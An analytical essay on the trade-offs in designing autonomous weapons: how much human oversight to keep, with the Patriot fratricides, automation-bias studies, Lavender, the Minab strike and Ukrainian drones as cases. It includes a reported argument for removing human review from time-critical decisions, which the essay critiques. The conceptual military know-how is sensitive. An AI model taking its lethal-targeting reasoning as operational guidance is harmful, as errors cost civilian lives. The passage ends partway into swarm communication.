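# Victory, security, safety and cost in the design of autonomous weapons

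## What autonomous weapons are, and the four aims of their designers

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact, and newer types search for targets over land and sea. Their designers have four aims: victory (the weapon succeeds in its mission against an enemy who resists), security (it withstands that enemy's attempts to interfere with it), safety (it does no unintended harm) and cost (its owner can afford it). These aims often conflict. For example, requiring an officer's approval before a ship's gun fires makes the gun less likely to fire on an airliner but more likely to fire too late at a missile.

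### Definition and examples

The usual starting point is the definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs the US Department of Defense's own work in this field. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target here means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The first edition, from 2012, had "human operator". The department has since dropped "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it also defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

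The definition depends on what a weapon does, not how intelligent it is. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the directive in other respects, found this helpful because it avoids a debate about free will and the moral autonomy of machines. A crude device can therefore qualify, while a sophisticated program that only recommends targets to an officer does not. A UN group of government experts agreed on much the same idea in September 2026. The American wording may still change, because a presidential memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, including its definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update rather than a rewrite.

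A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but "any tank of this model" does not. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. The difference between the two can be small. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself, yet the Pentagon classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the group of vehicles.

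A remotely flown drone is uncrewed, meaning nobody is on board, but it may have no autonomy over its weapons. With an aircraft such as the Reaper, a crew on the ground flies it and decides when it fires. Autonomy depends on what is left for people to do once the weapon is on, wherever they are, so a destroyer with hundreds of sailors can carry an autonomous gun.

The oldest familiar case is Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles according to criteria its crew set beforehand. Heller (2023) cites it as an example of autonomous weapons with a long history in defence. It causes little controversy because, according to E-International Relations (2021), Phalanx and similar systems work within strict limits that they cannot alter, and because they shoot at munitions, which raises few legal or ethical questions.

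The Israeli Harpy is more contentious. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, in this case a radar transmitter, and then dives into it. Some classifications list it as semi-autonomous. WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), an article in a law and technology journal, calls that misleading, since the Harpy can select and attack targets independently. The article is right under the definition above, because whoever launches a Harpy to search an area has chosen a type of target rather than a specific group.

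A third example is the US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979. It was a torpedo in a capsule with its own sonar, anchored to the seabed. Once activated, the mine could detect a hostile submarine, classify it and release the torpedo with no further human involvement.

### The position of the human

Writers on these weapons place the human in one of three positions. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack. A human is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have modes of this kind, which their designers built for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both systems can revert quickly to human control. A human is out of the loop when nobody approves the attack or can step in, as with CAPTOR after its activation. Strictly, a weapon with a human in the loop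 is not autonomous, but it matters here because it is the alternative a designer gives up by choosing autonomy.

How much a person on the loop can achieve depends on when they notice the error. In 2003 a Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Defense One (2015) stresses that the operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it did more damage. Such supervision limits how often a system repeats a mistake, but it did not save the pilots.

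An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposes dropping the term "loop" on the ground that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet the officer who fired it is still accountable. This seems right about responsibility, since a person who is out of the loop has still chosen the weapon, the place and the time. But the three terms have a narrower use, which is to distinguish weapons by whether anyone can prevent a particular attack after activation. That affects how fast the weapon acts, what radio links it needs and how long an error can continue. The terms are also in official use. US targeting doctrine, as NDTV reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes present practice as "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI initiates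 actions and humans monitor them.

### The four aims

The literature mostly addresses one or two of the aims at a time. The division into four is a way to organize that literature, not an established doctrine. The terms need careful definition because ordinary usage conflates several of them.

Victory, as a design aim, means that the weapon succeeds in its mission against an enemy who resists. It is narrower than winning a battle or a war. Designers can express it as the share of missions in which the weapon does what its commander sent it to do while the enemy hides, moves, puts out decoys and shoots back. A trial against a parked truck on an open range is easier because it leaves out this resistance, so the Department of Defense asks for confidence that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

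Security means resistance to deliberate enemy interference. The enemy may jam the weapon (drown its radio or satellite signals in noise), deceive its sensors with false signals or decoys, capture it and take it apart, or hack its software. Such interference can make a mission fail, so security serves victory, but the two aims sometimes differ. An enemy who shoots a drone down has resisted that attack, while one who captures it intact and learns how it recognises targets may leave that day's mission unaffected but do much more harm to later ones.

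Designers use "safety" to mean freedom from three kinds of unintended harm: harm to civilians, harm to the weapon's own side, and unwanted escalation. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers most of the first two. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond acceptable levels. Escalation can happen without either of the other harms. For example, if an autonomous boat fires on a foreign patrol vessel during a crisis, it could start a war that neither government wanted, even if it hits no civilians or friendly forces.

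Cost is the money, time, people and testing that a weapon takes to build, field and run. The purchase price is only the most visible part. Under the US directive, for instance, the armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, train and certify operators, and test again after later changes to check that safety features have not degraded. If a weapon's software changes monthly, they must repeat some of this work each month.

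Of the four aims, safety and security are the two that people most often confuse. Safety problems arise by accident, while security problems are caused by an enemy. The Department of Defense calls both "failure", a term that covers human error, malfunctions and faulty code as well as cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. One term is enough for a commander who wants to know whether the weapon will work, but a designer needs to separate the two because an enemy can make a failure happen more often than it would by chance. Suppose a target-recognition program mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in one scene out of 1,000. If scenes arrive by chance, the error rate is 0.1%, and testing can estimate it. But an enemy who discovers which scene triggers the mistake can stage it every time, so the rate measured in testing no longer applies. A single event can also belong to both categories.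 If an enemy tricks a weapon into striking a hospital, weak security has led to unintended harm.

Safety is also different from reliability. A reliable weapon does what its specification requires, so a mine specified to explode under any heavy vehicle is perfectly reliable if it destroys every ambulance on a road. A weapon can err by failing to strike a lawful target or by striking something that is not one (a false positive), and a single reliability figure does not show how often each error happens or how severe it is. Defense One describes hypothetical autonomous weapons that perform perfectly 99.99% of the time and fail badly in the remainder. That is one expected failure in 10,000 engagements, and the harm depends on whether the failure is a dud or a salvo at friendly aircraft. A weapon that never fires is entirely safe but useless. The Pentagon's directive calls for failures to be minimised,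 but it expressly rules out achieving this with such a weapon. Its aim is to keep risk acceptable while the weapon still meets its mission.

Finally, legality is a separate test. The law of war permits some attacks that foreseeably kill civilians, as long as the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage, so a lawful strike can do grave harm. A deliberate massacre is a crime but not an accident, while a weapon that goes off in its own depot in peacetime is unsafe but may not break any law of war. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that autonomous weapons can fail harmfully in a wider range of situations than humanitarian law covers. A separate CNAS paper on operational risk likewise sets aside law and ethics and covers only how the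 danger of autonomous weapons differs from that of weapons with a human in the loop.

### When a trade-off exists

It is tempting to treat every pair of aims as a trade-off, so that each gain in safety must come out of victory. That is true only among the best available designs. Take three imaginary weapons that cost the same and are equally secure:

| Design | Missions that succeed | Missions with a wrong strike |
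|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 1% |
| C | 65% | 3% |

An armed force that now uses C can do better on both counts by switching to A or B. Over 100 missions, A brings 15 more successes and one fewer wrong strike than C, while B brings five more successes and two fewer wrong strikes. Neither switch is a trade-off, so nobody who cares about both aims has a reason to keep C. Choosing between A and B does involve a trade-off, because B makes one fewer wrong strike per 100 missions than A but has ten fewer successes. Economists call the set of designs that no alternative beats on every count the Pareto frontier. Strictly speaking, a trade-off is a move from one design on this frontier to another.

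Whether B is worth it depends on what a wrong strike hits and what a failed mission leads to, which these numbers don't include. A loss in one aim can also become a loss in another. If the force needs 560 successful missions whichever weapon it buys, A requires 700 missions and makes 14 wrong strikes, while B requires 800 missions and makes eight. The two weapons are then equal on victory, but avoiding six wrong strikes takes 100 extra missions, a seventh more than A requires.

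A low cost can also make a rejected design worth reconsidering. If C costs a tenth as much as A, the same budget buys ten missions with C for every one with A. C then achieves about eight times as many successes, but with nearly twice as many wrong strikes per success, so it is no longer simply worse than A. Any claim that a new weapon is better all round therefore needs checking against all four aims, not just the two its maker reported.

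The frontier moves as technology improves. CNAS gives the example of guided bombs. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, so the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at once to make a hit likely. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average, so a commander can use fewer of them, with smaller warheads. Bombing became both more effective and safer for civilians. But precision doesn't prevent strikes on misidentified targets. CNAS notes that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, and that human operators made most of the errors.

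The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an abandoned American project, illustrates a choice on the frontier. It was a small munition meant to find mobile missile launchers, which fire and then hide. It could fly out 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon's leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially if it searched a wider area or for longer to find more launchers. A data link would have let a person check its targets, but it would also have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to attack. According to CNAS, these concerns kept the Pentagon from fielding LOCAAS, and all four aims played a part in the decision.

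CAPTOR had even less human supervision, but the navy put it into service because it operated on the ocean floor. The mine's program ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A figure such as "2% wrong strikes" therefore applies to a design only in a particular setting, and the same weapon would have a different error rate in a busy strait or a city.

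### Other framings

Two other accounts also present the problem as a choice among competing goods. E-International Relations adapts a saying of the bicycle engineer Keith Bontrager, "strong, light, cheap: pick two", into "effective, deployable, accountable: pick two". The article argues that the debate over regulation is framed so that this choice looks inescapable, not that engineering forces it, and that accountability is the most likely of the three to be given up. "Pick two" is a stronger claim than a trade-off, because a buyer choosing between A and B gives up only some safety or some success, while the bicycle rule eliminates one of the three goods entirely. Accountability is not one of the four aims, nor does it follow from them, since a weapon can be safe, secure, effective and cheap while nobody answers for the rare attack that goes wrong.

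Jacob Scott, a US Army chaplain writing in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, prefers an "iron triangle", a name project managers use for the tension between scope, time and cost. The corners of Scott's triangle are technological progress, ethical acceptability and the coherence of strategy, meaning how well a weapon fits a state's ends, ways and means. The scheme is for national leaders deciding whether to have such weapons at all, and an engineer comparing two prototypes would find little in it to measure. Scott also concedes that the triangle is not zero-sum, since a state can give itself more room for decision and improve its technology while keeping an acceptable ethical position. In terms of the three imaginary weapons, that state has either been using C or has found a design better than both A and B.

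## Human approval and speed of response

Anyone who must approve an attack needs time to look, judge and answer. How much time a defender has depends on how far away it detects the threat and how fast the threat approaches:

time available = detection distance ÷ closing speed

If a ship's radar detects a missile at 25 km and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives in 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second it arrives in 28 seconds.

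Suppose that an officer takes 15 seconds to approve fire on a missile, that the ship needs 20 seconds to launch an interceptor and see whether it hit, and that each interceptor hits 70% of the time. Against the slower missile, an automatic defence has time for four attempts, and the missile survives all four in about 1% of cases. Waiting for approval leaves time for only three attempts, which raises the figure to about 3%. Against the faster missile, the automatic defence has time for one attempt, which fails 30% of the time. Waiting for approval leaves only 13 seconds, which is too short for any attempt, so every missile gets through.

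### Many threats at once

An attack by many drones further shortens the time available for each decision. If a base detects 20 drones at 2 km, flying at 40 metres per second, they arrive in 50 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each drone can review at most five, and the fifth approval comes just as the drones arrive. To review all 20, the base would need four operators working in parallel, sensors that reach 8 km, or an operator who takes two and a half seconds per drone. More operators and better sensors cost money, and an operator with two and a half seconds per drone is unlikely to decide carefully.

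The operator is equally overloaded in both designs. With a human in the loop, the weapon holds fire on the other 15 drones, and they get through. With a human on the loop, it fires at all 20, and nobody stops the shot if one of the 15 that went unchecked is a friendly aircraft.

A single approval can also cover a group. An operator who studies the whole formation for ten seconds and then approves an attack on all of it still has 40 seconds left. This works well if everything in the formation is hostile, but otherwise one mistaken approval can lead to several wrong shots.

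Sometimes detection, rather than human approval, limits the response to an attack. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the drone went undetected. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) adds that no alarm sounded, and that soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. A weapon that needed no approval would have done no better, because it would have had no target.

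### Planned strikes

This arithmetic does not apply to a fixed target. If an air force plans to bomb a bridge tomorrow, an hour of checking today does not make the attack less likely to succeed. Mobile missile launchers are an intermediate case, because a long check may give them time to hide but does not expose the attacker to a missile that is seconds away.

Much of the current dispute about speed concerns planned strikes and decision-support software, which is not an autonomous weapon. The software sorts intelligence and recommends targets. People then approve the targets, and aircraft or missiles strike them. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven with 20 people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting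 cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000.

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each check could have taken longer than that, because staff can check targets in advance and in parallel. The average is close to the 83 seconds that the imaginary ship has against the slower missile, but the enemy sets the ship's deadline, whereas an attacker largely sets its own. An attacker may have good reason to hurry, for example to catch aircraft on the ground, but that reason doesn't apply to a building that will still be there a week later.

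### The argument that the faster side wins

An opinion piece of 2026 in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the case for removing people from some decisions. It starts from the cycle that officers call OODA, for observe, orient, decide and act. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but it cannot speed up a person's decision.
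2. As long as a person decides, the whole cycle therefore runs at human speed.
3. An enemy may let machines run the entire cycle.
4. In some contests, the difference in speed determines who wins.
5. In those contests, human review can cause defeat.

The first two premises are sound for decisions a person makes on the spot, but not for decisions made in advance. The third is a reasonable guess about the enemy. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, and the evidence for it comes from cyber warfare. The piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026, so a defender who takes several days to review each repair is now too slow.

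This evidence applies poorly to missiles and drones. Attacks on software speed up as AI improves, but a missile at 300 metres per second takes 83 seconds to cover 25 km whether a person or a program launched it. AI can still put pressure on the defender by shortening the time before launch and increasing the number of weapons that arrive together, but flight time puts a physical limit on that pressure. The piece claims only that a particular class of decisions needs machine speed, and accepts that the argument is harder to make for lethal force.

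The usual reply is that speed helps only if the decision is right. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist, says that autonomous weapons matter for deterrence and arms races because they may act faster and may leave people with less control over choices in battle. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory.

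Whether faster decisions help depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose each correct decision gains one point and each wrong one loses five. A system that is right 90% of the time gains 0.4 points per decision on average, so making ten times as many decisions brings ten times the gain. If it is right only 80% of the time, it loses 0.2 points per decision on average, and the extra speed multiplies the loss. The break-even accuracy is about 83%, and it rises when errors are more serious, such as when a wrong shot might start a war.

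Horowitz has also described a reason other than speed for removing the human. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts a thought experiment in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that automatically fire on any Soviet ship crossing the line. If Moscow believed this, it would know that no American officer could lose their nerve and hold fire, and it might turn its ships back. But the Soviets could easily have taken the threat for a bluff, and a malfunction could have started the fighting that the blockade was meant to prevent.

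The Cipher Brief also questions the purpose of human review, since the machine saves no time if the reviewer repeats its work, and the reviewer adds little otherwise. But checking an answer is often much quicker than finding it. A program might search 10,000 images and pick out ten possible launchers, which an analyst can examine in a few minutes. The piece concedes that reviewers catch errors, some of them obvious. The value of human approval therefore depends on whether the reviewer has the time, evidence and inclination to disagree.

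### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can run with a human in the loop (its semi-automatic mode) or on the loop (its automatic mode). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units with people at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the aircraft's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The investigators also found that the system's crew had followed existing procedures. The crew could have refused to fire, but those procedures gave them no reason to refuse.

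Commanders then tried to add a human check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was launched. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order served as approval to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

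Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised. The Army had cut training and taught crews to trust the system, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This is one specialist's judgment, but Defense Science Board (2005), the summary of an official inquiry, also describes a largely automatic protocol and operators trained to trust the software.

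The inquiry's figures also show why a small error rate was so dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie, but by Hawley's count those were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system will be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

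Automation did achieve its main purpose. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed every one, and none caused any damage or deaths. The inquiry still recommended more operator control, partly because the designers had built the automatic protocol for heavy missile attacks that never came. But more control can also delay the response. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for every shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively stopped Patriot from defending against them. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

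An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the "ready" order, but Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes this problem with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A person in this position takes the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Someone who approves a system's actions can thus be held responsible without having much real control.

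Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on either tendency in a military setting, which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

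Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft with partly or wholly hidden features, and had either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

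People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them cautious again. People who had done badly during practice also switched more often than those who had done well.

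But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would have given 2.5. Following advice is often sensible for someone who can barely do the task, so the experiment is better evidence of who relies on machines than of who relies on them too much.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias itself. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%, including trials in which the advice was right. A statistical model estimated that, when the advice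 was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

Cadets and the public were both much more likely to make the opposite error, and each group rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the machine. Besides their training, the cadets differed from the public because they were volunteers from a selective academy, took the test three years later, and had done far better in the practice rounds. The results suggest that military education may reduce automation bias, but they do not establish it. The test also did not cover failures to act when a machine raises no alarm.

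An approver who rejects correct proposals also makes the weapon less effective. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but also refuses 10% of the correct proposals prevents 40 wrong attacks and blocks 95 correct ones. In a planned bombing campaign this may be worthwhile, because staff can re-examine the 95 targets the next day. In missile defence there is no time to reconsider, so nobody would try to stop 95 incoming missiles.

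In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Lavender, Minab and the Chinese ship

Three recent cases provide evidence about whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation corrects its errors. The cases involve decision-support software, so they don't directly show how well autonomous weapons choose targets.

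Lavender is an Israeli program that identified suspected Hamas members as targets for bombing in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the program's recommendations, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At that rate, soldiers who approved 1,000 recommendations without real checks would be approving attacks on up to 100 misidentified people.

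Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had decided to accept. If so, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much error to tolerate. An operator who applied that standard faithfully would have let those errors through, however long they spent on each name.

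On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The site had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that for years, satellite images had shown a wall, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a base of the Revolutionary Guards.

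Sources disagree about the number of deaths. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which follows Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon inquiry, puts the number of children killed at 123, while Middle East Eye quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying 168. Other figures include adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's count of 157 dead, and a statement by the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, reports at least 175. Counting adults explains some of the variation, but not the gap between the two figures for children.

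AI's role is also uncertain, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site as a target. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. No source establishes that the software ordered the attack by itself. The head of US Central Command said that people kept final authority over targets, and retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision.

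The people who approved the strike relied on the same outdated record as the software, so their review did not prevent it. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, staff apparently expected Maven to detect stale intelligence. Each safeguard therefore depended on the other. Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Because a school does not move, another day of checking would have had almost no military disadvantage. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

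The third case ended without violence. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating, the belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought it had almost started a war. The analyst missed the error, but the operation was slow enough for it to be found before anyone boarded the ship. It is not publicly known who found it or how.

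Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI hides the source further while making it easier to be confident. The underlying failure predates AI. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, approved the attack, which hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Several reports that agree are little use if they share the same mistake, so an approver most needs a source of information independent of the recommendation.

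The usual example of a person preventing disaster is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had learned to trust their system, Petrov was willing to believe that the machine was wrong.

### Oversight at the Ukrainian front

Ukraine uses AI both to find targets and to attack them, and gives people a different role in each, according to a second 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The Avengers platform searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. The Octopus interceptor drone can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.

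The concern in the piece is that exhausted analysts will end up approving whatever Avengers recommends. Whether this happens seems to depend largely on staffing. Twelve thousand targets a week is one about every 50 seconds, which is too fast for one person. But if each check takes five minutes, 25 people could do the 1,000 hours of work in a 40-hour week. Even 25 trained analysts may be hard to spare for a country whose front-line units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, but that is a shortage of staff rather than a limit of human reaction time. The piece gives no figures for how often Ukrainian reviewers reject a target or approve a wrong one, so its claim that oversight there is eroding is plausible but unproven.

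Octopus faces a real time limit, because the enemy decides when its drones arrive and how many come at once. The authors argue that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack could cause more civilian and military deaths than letting the interceptors fire under rules set beforehand. Operating in the air also helps. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work in the sky or on the open ocean, where fewer objects can confuse them. On a city street, a person crouching by the road could be a child playing or someone planting a bomb.

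Keeping people close to each attack can also get them killed. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to an elite Russian drone unit. Ukraine wants operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them but requires a radio link that the enemy can jam. Ukraine ultimately wants full autonomy. The recommendation for now is human approval of each attack where decisions are slow and the stakes are high, and supervised autonomy for defence against fast attacks in large numbers.

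### Approval in advance

People can also make the decision before the threat appears. A ship's crew does this when it sets the criteria for a Phalanx gun to fire. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal version, the advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would specify what a weapon may do when events move too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody could stay alert.

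The people writing such a directive would first need to know the weapon well from trials, exercises and simulations. Devitt suggests slowing the simulation down for a very fast system, so that they can examine each decision, and speeding it up for a slow one, such as an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol. For a swarm, they would run many simulations at full speed and study how the results vary.

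A commander who approves fire in advance can limit the time, the area and the targets. For example, a ship's captain might allow an automatic defence to fire for 30 minutes, within 10 km of the ship, at objects that approach faster than 280 metres per second. If two civilian aircraft pass through that area every hour, a 30-minute approval exposes one of them on average, while a 24-hour approval exposes 48. A smaller area would expose fewer. The minimum speed excludes airliners, which cruise at about 250 metres per second. It also excludes a cruise missile flying at 240, so the captain would need another defence against that.

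Limits on target type work only if the weapon classifies objects correctly. In 2003 Patriot was supposed to shoot only at missiles, but it classified the Tornado as one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needs much more restrictive rules. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. If the system may not fire into a corridor at all, it will not shoot down a misidentified aircraft there, but it also cannot stop an enemy missile that flies through the corridor.

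Advance approval allows careful thought, because people can take days over a decision that the weapon will carry out in a fraction of a second. It also preserves responsibility, since identifiable people chose the limits and could foresee the likely results. But it removes the chance to respond to something nobody foresaw, such as a medical helicopter entering the area. A person on the loop can restore some of that chance where there is time to intervene. The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander decides about other people's lives. The weapon also applies its instructions as written, so it can't interpret the commander's wishes when something unexpected happens, as a doctor can with a patient's. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for advance approval to satisfy law and ethics.

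An advance approval also relies on intelligence that can go out of date, so the time limit needs to cover the intelligence as well as the permission to fire. The targeting record at Minab was years old. If the approval had required someone to check recent satellite images, that person would probably have seen the playground.

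## Encryption, bandwidth and coordination in swarms

A person can correct or stop a weapon after launch only if a message reaches it. Messages matter just as much within a swarm, a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate and act together. Most of these messages travel by radio, and an enemy can listen to them, forge them, jam them or use them to locate the transmitter. Encryption protects against listening and forgery. In most cases, it has larger drawbacks than its use of bandwidth, which critics often complain about.

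### What the members of a swarm send

The most basic message is a drone's position and speed, which its neighbours need to avoid hitting it. A drone may also report what its sensors have found, which target it has taken and how much battery it has left. The operators need some of this information and send back orders, boundaries and cancellations.

Without such messages, drones duplicate one another's work. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, they attack about 6.5 different targets on average. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) describes a live contest between US military academies with up to 25 drones a side. Swarms did better when a program gave each drone a different target than when each drone chased the nearest enemy. Such a program needs either perfect communication or a complete picture of the scene on every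 drone.

The same researchers ran nearly ten million simulations of an underwater search. Each vehicle sweeps its own strip of seabed with sonar, and the strip counts as searched only if the data gets back to base. A vehicle that is lost takes its data with it unless it has already shared the data with a neighbour. To avoid detection, neighbours communicate only when they pass within a few metres of each other. The results depend mainly on a single number, the effective swarm size:

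effective size = N × V × R ÷ (λ × A)

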